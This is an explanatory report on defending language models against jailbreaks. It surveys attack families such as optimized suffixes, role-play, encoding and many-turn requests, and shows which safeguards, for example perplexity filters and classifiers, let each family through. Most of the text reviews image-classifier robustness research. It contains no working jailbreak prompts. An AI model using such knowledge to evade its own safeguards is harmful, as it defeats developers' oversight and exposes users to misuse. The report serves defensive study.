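# What research on unforeseen attacks teaches about defending language models against jailbreaks

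## What are unforeseen attacks, jailbreaks and misuse safeguards?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model (the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to give help that its developer wants it to refuse. Developers try to prevent this with misuse safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Designers build each safeguard with particular attacks in mind, usually published ones. An unforeseen attack is one that the designer did not know of or plan for. Research on image classifiers found that defenses built for one kind of attack often gave little protection against other kinds, and there is reason to suspect the same of language model safeguards.

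A simple filter shows where the suspicion comes from. Since 2023 attackers have had search programs that find optimized suffixes: strings, often unreadable, that make a model more likely to comply when they follow a harmful request. Because the strings look like gibberish, an obvious defense is to measure how improbable a prompt is as text. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right),$$

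where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) after the tokens before it. Fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high, so the filter blocks every prompt above some threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried this on five small open models. At most 1% of the suffix prompts got past the filter on any of them, although the attack had succeeded up to 96% of the time on an unfiltered model.

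Perplexity filters are less effective when the attacker drops the suffix and rewords the same request in ordinary prose. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), put a perplexity filter in front of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran nine attacks against it. The filter let through 62% of the suffix prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, and the filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. They count this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records all come from the same 100 prompts, so the sample is smaller than it sounds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads.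 Perplexity thresholds worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones.

The filter's inventors claimed only that it catches statistically unusual strings, as Pratap and colleagues point out. A reworded request is not statistically unusual, so missing one is not a malfunction. The 62% figure is more troubling, because it concerns the attack the filter was designed to catch. Wang and colleagues used a different target model and took their threshold from a different set of prompts, and either change could explain why their result differs from the earlier one. Few people would now rely on perplexity alone. The harder cases are safeguards whose designers hope for broad protection and whose blind spots nobody can work out from a formula.

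### Adversarial examples, threat models and adversarial training

The idea of an unforeseen attack comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. For example, given an image $x$ of a dog, an attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes a classifier label $x+\delta$ as something else, while a person still sees a dog.

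To study this, researchers have to fix what the attacker may do. That is the threat model: the set of changes to an input that the attacker can make, usually stated together with how much of the system the attacker can see. (A white-box attacker sees the model's internals. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs.) Most image work bounds the size of $\delta$ by one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon .$$

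The L-infinity bound lets an attacker change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The L2 bound limits the total size of the change, so the attacker can concentrate much of it in a few pixels. Small norms became the standard because of the surprising fact that a machine can misclassify images that look fine to people.

Adversarial training is the best-known defense. For each batch of training images, the developer runs an attack against the current model, finds a change within the threat model that does a lot of damage, and then trains the model to give the right label anyway. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

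$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $\ell$ the training loss and $S$ the set of allowed changes. Everything depends on $S$. If $S$ contains small pixel changes, the training gives the model no direct reason to resist fog, snow or a warped picture. Jain and colleagues note that researchers regard adversarial training as the strongest defense in several domains and that it still protects against only a narrow class of attacks.

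*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) named the problem. It defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defense's designer does not know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged. It also introduces ImageNet-UA, a benchmark built from attacks reserved for testing.

Text has no equally natural $S$. Jain and colleagues observe that people do not check the inputs to a language model, so an attacker gains little by keeping a change invisible. They add that the only hard limit is the length of text the model accepts, and propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. In practice, researchers mostly describe attacks on language models by type.

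### Jailbreaks and their families

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, defines a jailbreak as follows. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to get a new prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge, either a person or another model, decides that the response fulfills the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge looks at the original request because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The harmful intent has to survive the transformation, just as the true label has to in the image case.

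An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. These are the main ones:

- Optimized suffixes: a search program finds a string, often unreadable, that the attacker adds to the request.
- Paraphrase: the attacker makes the same request in different, fluent words.
- Role-play: the attacker places the request inside a fiction or asks the model to answer as a character.
- Encoding: the attacker writes the request in a cipher or some other notation that the model can decode.
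- Other languages: the attacker asks in a language, often one with little training data, in which the model refuses less reliably.
- Many-turn conversations: the attacker spreads the request over several messages, each of which may look harmless.
- Long contexts filled with examples: the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies.

Researchers have no agreed way to sort attacks into families. Wang and colleagues use five categories and Xu and colleagues use seven, while *Guarding the Guardrails* sorts 50 techniques into seven families of its own. Both surveys group optimized suffixes with AutoDAN, a search method that produces readable prompts, because both attacks come from an optimizer. Yet Wang and colleagues' perplexity filter stopped 38% of the suffix prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts. The filter separates readable from unreadable text, regardless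 of how the attacker produced it. Someone who tuned the filter on suffixes and then tested it on AutoDAN could call the test "same family" or "new family", depending on the taxonomy.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests without outside help. The developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining them. According to Xu and colleagues, this adds little extra computation when the model runs, and the protection stays with the model wherever it is used, but developers must repeat the work for every model.

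Safeguard classifiers, which many papers call guardrails, are separate models that label text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier reads the request before the main model answers, so it can stop the exchange early, but it has to recognize harmful requests even when the attacker has disguised them. An output classifier reads the answer, so it doesn't have to decode the request, but it can't act until there is an answer to read. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the classifiers on its Fable 5 model as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous or potentially dangerous cybersecurity uses. Classifiers can also use more than two categories. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into ones to allow, monitor or block.

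Probes read the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A probe is typically a small classifier trained to recognize activation patterns associated with harmful requests or jailbreaks. Using one requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has if the model is closed.

Account monitoring tracks users' behavior over time. A single odd prompt is weak evidence of misuse, but a developer can look for users who keep sending them. Jain and colleagues suggest that the perplexity filter is better used for this than for blocking prompts outright.

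Developers stack these layers, and a jailbreak has to get past all of them. For example, all of the AutoDAN prompts passed the perplexity filter, but only 2% succeeded, because Llama-3 itself refused the rest.

### Attack success rate and false refusal rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. For $N$ attempts, it is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k$, where $S_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

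A system can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, or a false refusal rate of zero by having no safeguards. Xu and colleagues mention a subtler case, in which a defense scores as robust because it always returns safe-looking but uninformative text. Real safeguards fall between these extremes, and a change that improves one rate often worsens the other. The perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues flagged 6 to 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% in its worst configuration. They call losing one harmless request in ten untenable. If a service receives a million requests a day and a hundred of them are attacks, a filter with a 10% false refusal rate blocks about 100,000 harmless requests to catch at most a hundred harmful ones.

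Considering false refusals alongside attack success can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier called WildGuard and found that it cut the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 14.3% when it read only the prompt, and to 15.8% when it also read the answer. But the prompt-only version wrongly refused more than 10% of OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with less than 5% for the version that also read the answer. The false refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are tested, because a safeguard can handle everyday instructions well and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

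The attack success rate has problems of its own, even with a false refusal rate beside it.

- It mixes the safeguard with the model underneath. In the tests by Pratap and colleagues, four of six models refused all 100 single-turn attacks with no added defense, so on those models no filter could have shown any benefit. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, recommends running the same system with and without the attack for this sort of reason.
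- It is noisy. Pratap and colleagues report that success against Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter in place. The filter had flagged nothing, so it cannot have caused the drop. Differences of that size between two defenses in the same study deserve little weight.
- It hides effort. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak every frontier model it tested, but that the time needed had risen for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A table of success rates would not show that progress.

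For this report's purposes, averaging over attack families hides the most information. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 23.9% with the perplexity filter and 23.7% without it, but the filter caught more than a third of the attacks in one family and none in the others.

### New examples, held-out families and adaptive attacks

People say that a safeguard "generalizes to new attacks" when they mean quite different things, and the perplexity filter can serve to separate them.

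A new suffix from the same search program is a new example of a known family of attacks. Any competent classifier should detect it after being trained on thousands of similar strings, even if that exact string wasn't among them. Detecting it doesn't show whether the filter can also detect role-play jailbreaks.

A held-out attack family is one that the developer uses only to test a defense, not to build or tune it. For example, if the developer tunes a filter on suffixes and then tests it on role-play prompts, role-play is the held-out family. This is as close as a test can come to an unforeseen attack, because testers can only run attacks that someone has already thought of.

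An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defense under test, using knowledge of that defense. It can belong to an old or a new family of attacks. Jain and colleagues also tuned suffixes against their own filter and found that the attack lost most of its effectiveness, whereas *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes tuned suffixes with lower perplexity than natural prompts. Both attacks belong to a family that the filter's designers had foreseen. By contrast, the prompts that Pratap and colleagues used came mostly from public circulation and had not been adjusted to the filter, so the filter failed against attackers who did not know it was there.

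Many published evaluations use a static attack set, a fixed list of attack inputs written before the defense was tested. Such a list can include held-out families of attacks, but it doesn't adapt to the defense. Testers can go further by recombining known techniques. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, recombined more than 60 publicly documented techniques to search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found hundreds across two of four leading models and none in the other two, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true,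 because a search based on documented techniques can find no universal jailbreaks in a model that is still vulnerable to other techniques or to an attacker who keeps adjusting to its safeguards.

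## What happened when image classifiers met attacks they were not trained on?

Image researchers have tested classifiers on attacks held out of training since at least 2019. Classifiers trained against one kind of distortion usually became more resistant to other kinds too, contrary to the common summary that robustness does not transfer. But they remained much weaker against those other kinds than classifiers trained on them directly, and past a certain point, more training against the original distortion reduced their resistance to the others.

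### How ImageNet-UA works

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues introduced, reserves six attacks for testing. Developers may train their classifiers on anything else, including the two standard pixel attacks, L-infinity and L2. In the 2020 revision of the paper, from which the figures below come, these are the reserved attacks:

- L1: the attacker has a budget for the sum of all pixel changes, and can spend it on changing a few pixels a lot.
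- Elastic: the attacker warps the picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber.
- JPEG: the attacker alters the compressed version of the image, and the changes spread when the computer unpacks it.
- Fog: the attacker lays a fog-like haze over the scene.
- Snow: the attacker covers small patches with snowflakes.
- Gabor: the attacker overlays a patterned texture called Gabor noise.

In each case, a search program tunes the distortion to fool the classifier being attacked. Random fog or snow has little effect. Faint snowflakes tuned to the classifier caused more errors than a heavy random snowfall.

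Kang and colleagues worked with 100 classes of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They adversarially trained 48 models against eight attacks, the six reserved ones plus L-infinity and L2. Training on the reserved attacks looks like cheating, but those models only supply a yardstick. For an attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon$, the adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best accuracy that adversarial training on $A$ itself achieves. The Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) of a model $M$ compares its accuracy with that yardstick over six strengths:

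$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

A score near 100 means that $M$ does about as well as models whose developers knew the attack in advance.

The score is divided by the yardstick total because some attacks are much harsher than others. At the highest strength, the best JPEG-trained model classified only 1.1% of images correctly, while the best Fog-trained model managed 64.7%. Raw accuracies would make almost any model look good against Fog and hopeless against JPEG. For Elastic, the six yardstick accuracies are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. A model that averages 26% accuracy over the same six strengths has a total of 156, which is about 39% of 402.3, so it scores about 39. The code release by Kang, Sun and colleagues, *advex-uar*, includes all the yardstick values,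 so anyone can score a new classifier without doing any adversarial training.

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean over the six reserved attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big].$$

Testing each attack at six strengths guards against drawing conclusions from weak attacks alone. One L2-trained model seemed to resist warping well at low strengths, but only the high strengths showed that its robustness had not carried over. Kang and colleagues chose the range so that the weakest setting barely lowers the accuracy of a model trained on the attack, while the strongest either pushes that model below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people.

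### Training against one kind of pixel change

The table shows results for models trained on L-infinity or L2 changes of increasing size. L-infinity sizes are in brightness levels out of 255, and L2 sizes are on a different scale, so sizes can be compared only within the same norm.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
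| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, size 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, size 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, size 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Most researchers at the time both trained and tested classifiers on L-infinity attacks. Raising the attack size from 4 to 16 increases the L-infinity test score from 72.1 to 89.1, but mUAR falls from 42.3 to 37.5, and the score against L2, a close relative of L-infinity, also falls. A developer who tests only on L-infinity would therefore conclude that the classifier has become more robust and miss both declines. Kang and colleagues describe the same pattern for L1 in a 2019 post for OpenAI, where hardening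 a model against L-infinity first made it more robust to L1 and then less.

Kang and colleagues think the models fit L-infinity changes too closely and lose generality. Accuracy on clean images and mUAR both drop by about 11% between sizes 4 and 16, so part of the decline in mUAR may come from the models getting worse at recognizing things in general. This can't explain the whole decline, because L2 training also lowers clean accuracy, yet mUAR keeps rising until size 2400.

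The L2 rows are the best evidence that robustness transfers. Training on L2 changes alone raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores improved substantially against every reserved attack except Fog, including warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like small pixel changes. Even the L-infinity model trained far too hard scored 31.8, more than twice the undefended figure. But the best scores against each individual attack were all above 80 and often above 90, so L2 training closed roughly half of the gap between the undefended model and the best defenses. L2 training is clearly worth doing, but a developer who measures 88.5 on L2 and expects a similar score against the next attack will greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

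How much accuracy a classifier loses to an attack it was not trained on depends on the attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a smaller network against L2 changes on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. It classified 66.65% of images correctly under the L2 attack. They then gave the attacker a second option to use whenever it worked better. Accuracy was 66.52% when that option was recoloring the image and 0.76% when it was warping the image. The rise in attack success from familiar to held-out attacks is called the transfer gap. For this classifier, it was about 0.1 percentage points with recoloring and 66 points with warping.

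### Training against several attacks at once

Kang and colleagues tested whether training on two attacks protects a model better than training on one. In their joint adversarial training, they attacked every training image in both ways at each step and updated the model on whichever version gave the larger loss. Joint training on L-infinity and L2 took twice the computation of L2 training and raised mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9.

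Models trained on other pairs of attacks did worse, even against the attacks in their training mix. A model trained only on L1 at the largest size scored 87 against L1 and 59 against L-infinity. When L-infinity was added to the training, the scores fell to 62 and 44. A model trained on strong warping scored 91 against warping, while the corresponding jointly trained model scored 43. Better tuning might have improved some of these models, but the results don't support the idea that each added attack helps without any downside.

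In theory, resisting one attack can make a classifier vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a simple task where this happens in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ is small. Each weak feature alone carries almost no information about the label, but their sum is informative.

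An L-infinity attacker who can move every feature by $2\eta$ can't flip $x_0$, because $2\eta$ is far too small. The same attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so that the sum points to the wrong label. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 is in the opposite position. Spending all of it on $x_0$ flips that feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but a change of 2 is negligible against the sum of the weak features, which grows with $\sqrt{d}$. So a classifier that relies on $x_0$ loses to the L1 attacker, and one that relies on the weak features loses to the L-infinity attacker. Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier $f$ for this task satisfies

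$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\big]\ge\tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $R(f;S)$ is the error rate when the attacker can make any change in $S$. A classifier that always answers $+1$ does just as well. They prove nearly the same thing for L-infinity changes paired with small rotations and shifts.

The distributions in the theorem are much simpler than real data, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, and the effect was smaller in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained on several attacks usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained on each attack separately. That increase matters, though a developer might accept it.

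The exception was MNIST with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, where accuracy under attack was only about 50%. The model had appeared much stronger during training because it had learned to give misleading gradients, the slopes that most attacks follow to find a damaging change. The L1 and L2 attacks used in training therefore failed even though the model was still vulnerable, as attacks that don't use gradients showed. Some of the other accuracies may also be too high. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random starting points, which could have lowered their figures.

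Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that blend two kinds of change to an image, such as a small rotation with some pixel noise. When both changes were pixel noise, limited under different norms, blending them gained little over picking the better attack for each image. But a blend of noise and rotation was stronger than either alone. A defense that handles every attack on its list can therefore still fail against a combination of them.

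### Defenses that use no attacks

Kang and colleagues also tested models trained without adversarial images. One training method, AugMix, mixes simple random alterations of each image without searching for damaging ones. It raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 13.2 to 23.2. It also raised accuracy on clean images slightly, from 94.2% to 95.1%, whereas the best L2 training had lowered it by ten points.

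The gain was uneven. The Elastic score rose from 24.9 to 38.8 and the Snow score from 11.9 to 24.7, but the JPEG score stayed at 1.8. More data helped less: another network went from 13.4 to 19.0 after training on about a billion extra images. AugMix still falls far short of L2 training's 50.7. (The comparison is a loose one, since the AugMix model learned from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the L2 model from 100.)

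In 2023 Kang and colleagues, with Maximilian Kaufmann now first author, published a larger benchmark with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. The benchmark tests defenses on eight core attacks, and developers may use the other eleven for tuning. The core attacks still include JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, and the additions are wood-grain rings, shifted bands of color, colored polygons and pixelation. The new score, UA2, is the plain average accuracy over the eight core attacks at medium strength, so it is not comparable with mUAR.

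People could still recognize most of the attacked images. Human raters labeled 91.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.4% of the clean images, but their accuracy fell to 80.2% on the images with shifted color bands.

The following are accuracies in percent on the full set of ImageNet classes.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity | JPEG | Polygons | Snow | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
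| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 14.2 | 27.7 |

L2 training again beat L-infinity training on the same network. But the newer networks in the lower half of the table did better than either, and DINOv2 scored highest. DINOv2 is a large model that learned general image features from unlabeled pictures, with no adversarial training. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary progress in computer vision has at least partly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. The scores cover models that existed in 2023 and don't show how today's image models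 would do.

DINOv2's lead may also be smaller than it looks. When the researchers replaced their usual L-infinity attack with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All eight core attacks use the same kind of search as the weaker L-infinity attack, so a better search might lower DINOv2's UA2 score too. DINOv2 and the adversarially trained ViT-base perform about equally well on average, but DINOv2 is much better against polygons and much worse against JPEG.

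Tuning the distortions to fool a model can change which model looks more robust. With random distortions, the undefended ResNet-50 scored 55.2 and the L2-trained one scored 43.2. With tuned distortions, they scored 1.6 and 13.9. Someone who tested only with random fog and snow would have concluded that adversarial training was harmful.

Combining adversarial training with altered training pictures worked better than either alone. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training scored 37.3 and PixMix, another way of altering training pictures, scored 15.0. Together they scored 45.1, and clean accuracy rose too. Training on several pixel attacks also did better here than in the 2020 experiments. Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to train on, scored 51.1. The paper's main text compares this with an L2-trained model that scored 21.4, but that overstates the method's advantage, because a better-tuned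 L2 model elsewhere in the paper scored 45.8. Plain L-infinity training on a very large set of computer-generated pictures scored 51.5.

### Perceptual adversarial training and the containment objection

All the training so far used a narrow set of changes and relied on the robustness carrying over to other changes. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi tried to make the set as wide as possible. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), allows any change that leaves the picture looking about the same to a person. Since a person can't judge the pictures at every training step, PAT uses a stand-in called LPIPS, which runs both pictures through a neural network and measures the distance between their internal activations. An attacker may warp the picture, recolor it or add noise, as long as the LPIPS distance stays below a bound.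 The researchers claim that this set closely approximates all the imperceptible changes that fool a model, and suggest that the method could extend to audio and text.

Dai and colleagues report PAT's results on CIFAR-10 at two values of the LPIPS bound. In the worst-of-four column, the attacker uses whichever of the four attacks is most damaging for each image.

| LPIPS bound in training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recoloring | Worst of four |
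|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

With the wider bound, PAT gave useful protection against all four attacks without training on any of them specifically, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 15 points. With the narrower bound, warping attacks still succeeded almost every time. Ordinary L-infinity training left 2.5% accuracy against a similar set of four attacks, but that test allowed larger pixel changes and used a smaller network, so the comparison overstates PAT's advantage.

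Dai and colleagues object to calling these attacks unforeseen. The LPIPS attack, they note, is the strongest of all the threat models in the test and contains a large portion of the others. If a picture with slightly shifted colors is within the LPIPS bound, then PAT has already trained on pictures like it, whatever name the tester gives to the attack. They put this formally. Let $S(x)$ be the changes to an image $x$ that the developer trained on, and $T(x)$ the changes available to the attacker. If $T(x)\subseteq S(x)$ for every image, then

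$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in T(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y),$$

because the attacker's worst choice was available in training too. Dai and colleagues call this a foreseen adversary. They keep "unforeseen" for attackers who can do everything in $S$ and more. By that standard PAT's tests were largely tests of foreseen attacks, even though nobody had listed them.

The objection is right about what the test measured, but it is a weak criticism of PAT as a defense. Choosing a set of attacks wide enough to include ones nobody has thought of is a good way to prepare for them. It is less clear that PAT managed this. The inequality guarantees only that a model does at least as well against any subset of the attacks as against the full set, and PAT did poorly against the full set. The model trained with a bound of 1.0 classified only 9.8% of images correctly under the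 strongest LPIPS attack, even with the attacker held to a bound of 0.5. Most of the 64.5% accuracy against warping must therefore come from something other than the guarantee.

The set also depends on the network that measures the distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a version hardened against adversarial examples. Both measures are meant to capture what a person would notice, but PAT was fairly robust to attacks bounded by LPIPS and highly vulnerable to those bounded by the hardened version.

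A fairer test of PAT would use attacks its designers did not have in mind, and the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA comes close to that. On a 100-class subset, an undefended model scored 3.2, L-infinity training 17.5, L2 training 25.0 and PAT 26.2. The L2 figure is from the appendix. PAT's lead is larger in the main text, which lists the best norm-trained model at 22.6. PAT kept more clean accuracy than L2 training, 75.0% against 71.6%, but scored about one point higher on attacks such as snow and polygons. Many of these distortions are plainly visible and may lie outside the LPIPS bound, which would fit the containment objection.

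Dai and colleagues proposed variation regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss when a model's internal features change a lot between two attacked versions of the same picture. They derived it from a bound on how far robustness can drop under a wider attack. Adding it to PAT raised the ImageNet-UA score from 26.2 to 29.5, the highest in that comparison, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. On CIFAR-10, it helped most where PAT had been weakest. With PAT's bound at 0.5, accuracy against the worst of the four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, nearly all because the model resisted warping better, but accuracy against L-infinity fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

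## How far do the image results apply to language models?

The image results give good reason to expect that language model safeguards will be weaker against attack families missing from their training, but they don't show how much weaker. The theory behind these results requires a precisely defined set of possible attacks, which nobody has for text. Studies of how language models learn to refuse are more informative, and point to one weakness that image classifiers share and another that has no counterpart in images.

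### A limit on the damage from an unforeseen attack

Dai and colleagues, who proposed variation regularization, also worked out when robustness to one set of attacks should extend to a larger set. If $N(x)$ is the set of versions of an input $x$ that the attacker can submit, the adversarial risk of a classifier $f$ is its average loss when the attacker always picks the most damaging one:

$$L_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big).$$

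With an unforeseen adversary, the developer trains against a source threat model $S$ but faces a target threat model $T$ that strictly contains it, so $L_T(f)$ is at least as high as $L_S(f)$. The developer wants to know how much higher it can be.

To answer this, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into two parts, $f=g\circ h$. The feature extractor $h$ turns the input into a list of internal numbers, and $g$ turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of the features across $T$ is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of the same input, averaged over inputs:

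$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 .$$

The extra loss is at most a constant times this variation:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T).$$

Here $\rho$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the classifier's output, and $\sigma$ is the most the output of $g$ can change per unit change in the features.

For any input, the rise in worst-case loss can't exceed the largest difference in loss between a version in $T$ and a version in $S$. That difference is at most $\rho$ times the difference between the two outputs, and the difference between outputs is at most $\sigma$ times the distance between the two versions' features. Both versions lie in $T$, because $T$ contains $S$, so the distance between their features can't exceed the largest such distance within $T$. Averaging over inputs proves the bound.

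A designer can't apply the bound directly to an unforeseen attack, because computing $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ means searching $T$ for the two versions whose features differ most, and the designer doesn't know what $T$ contains. The designer can measure variation on $S$, but this helps only if some fixed function $s$ satisfies $\mathcal{V}(h,T)\le s(\mathcal{V}(h,S))$ for every feature extractor the training might produce. Dai and colleagues call $s$ an expansion function. They prove that one exists for a class of linear feature extractors when norms limit the pixel changes in both threat models. They also show that none exists in general when $S$ contains only the unaltered input, because the variation on $S$ is then zero however much the features change under attack.

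The bound can also be very loose, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated expansion functions from hundreds of saved models and used them to predict losses for a classifier trained against small L-infinity changes. When the attacker could make changes twice as large, the predicted loss was 12.85 and the actual loss was 2.44. For warping, the predicted loss was 9.87 and the actual loss was 5.13. The predictions also ranked the two attacks in the wrong order, since warping caused the higher actual loss.

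### From pixels to wording

To apply the idea to text, let $x$ be a harmful request and $T(x)$ be all the ways an attacker might ask for the same thing. The bound suggests that a safeguard will transfer to a new attack family if the safeguard's internal features change little when someone rewords, reframes or encodes the same request.

Applying the theorem to jailbreaks is a matter of interpretation, not proof. Nobody can list the members of $T(x)$, and the largest change in features across all possible wordings is probably too big for the bound to rule anything out. The theorem also concerns the loss on a single label, while a jailbreak succeeds or fails on a whole answer. The bound gives only a worst case, so a large change in features doesn't prove that a safeguard will fail. A safeguard whose features never changed would satisfy the bound perfectly, but it would have to treat every request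 alike.

Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which is a better guide for text. It replaces the variation with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{u\in T(x)} d\big(u,S(x)\big),$$

where $d(u,S(x))$ is the distance from the features of $u$ to those of the nearest version in $S(x)$. What matters is how far the most unfamiliar new attack lies from anything in $S$. On this view, a role-play jailbreak poses no new problem if its features are almost the same as those of a paraphrase that the safeguard already blocks.

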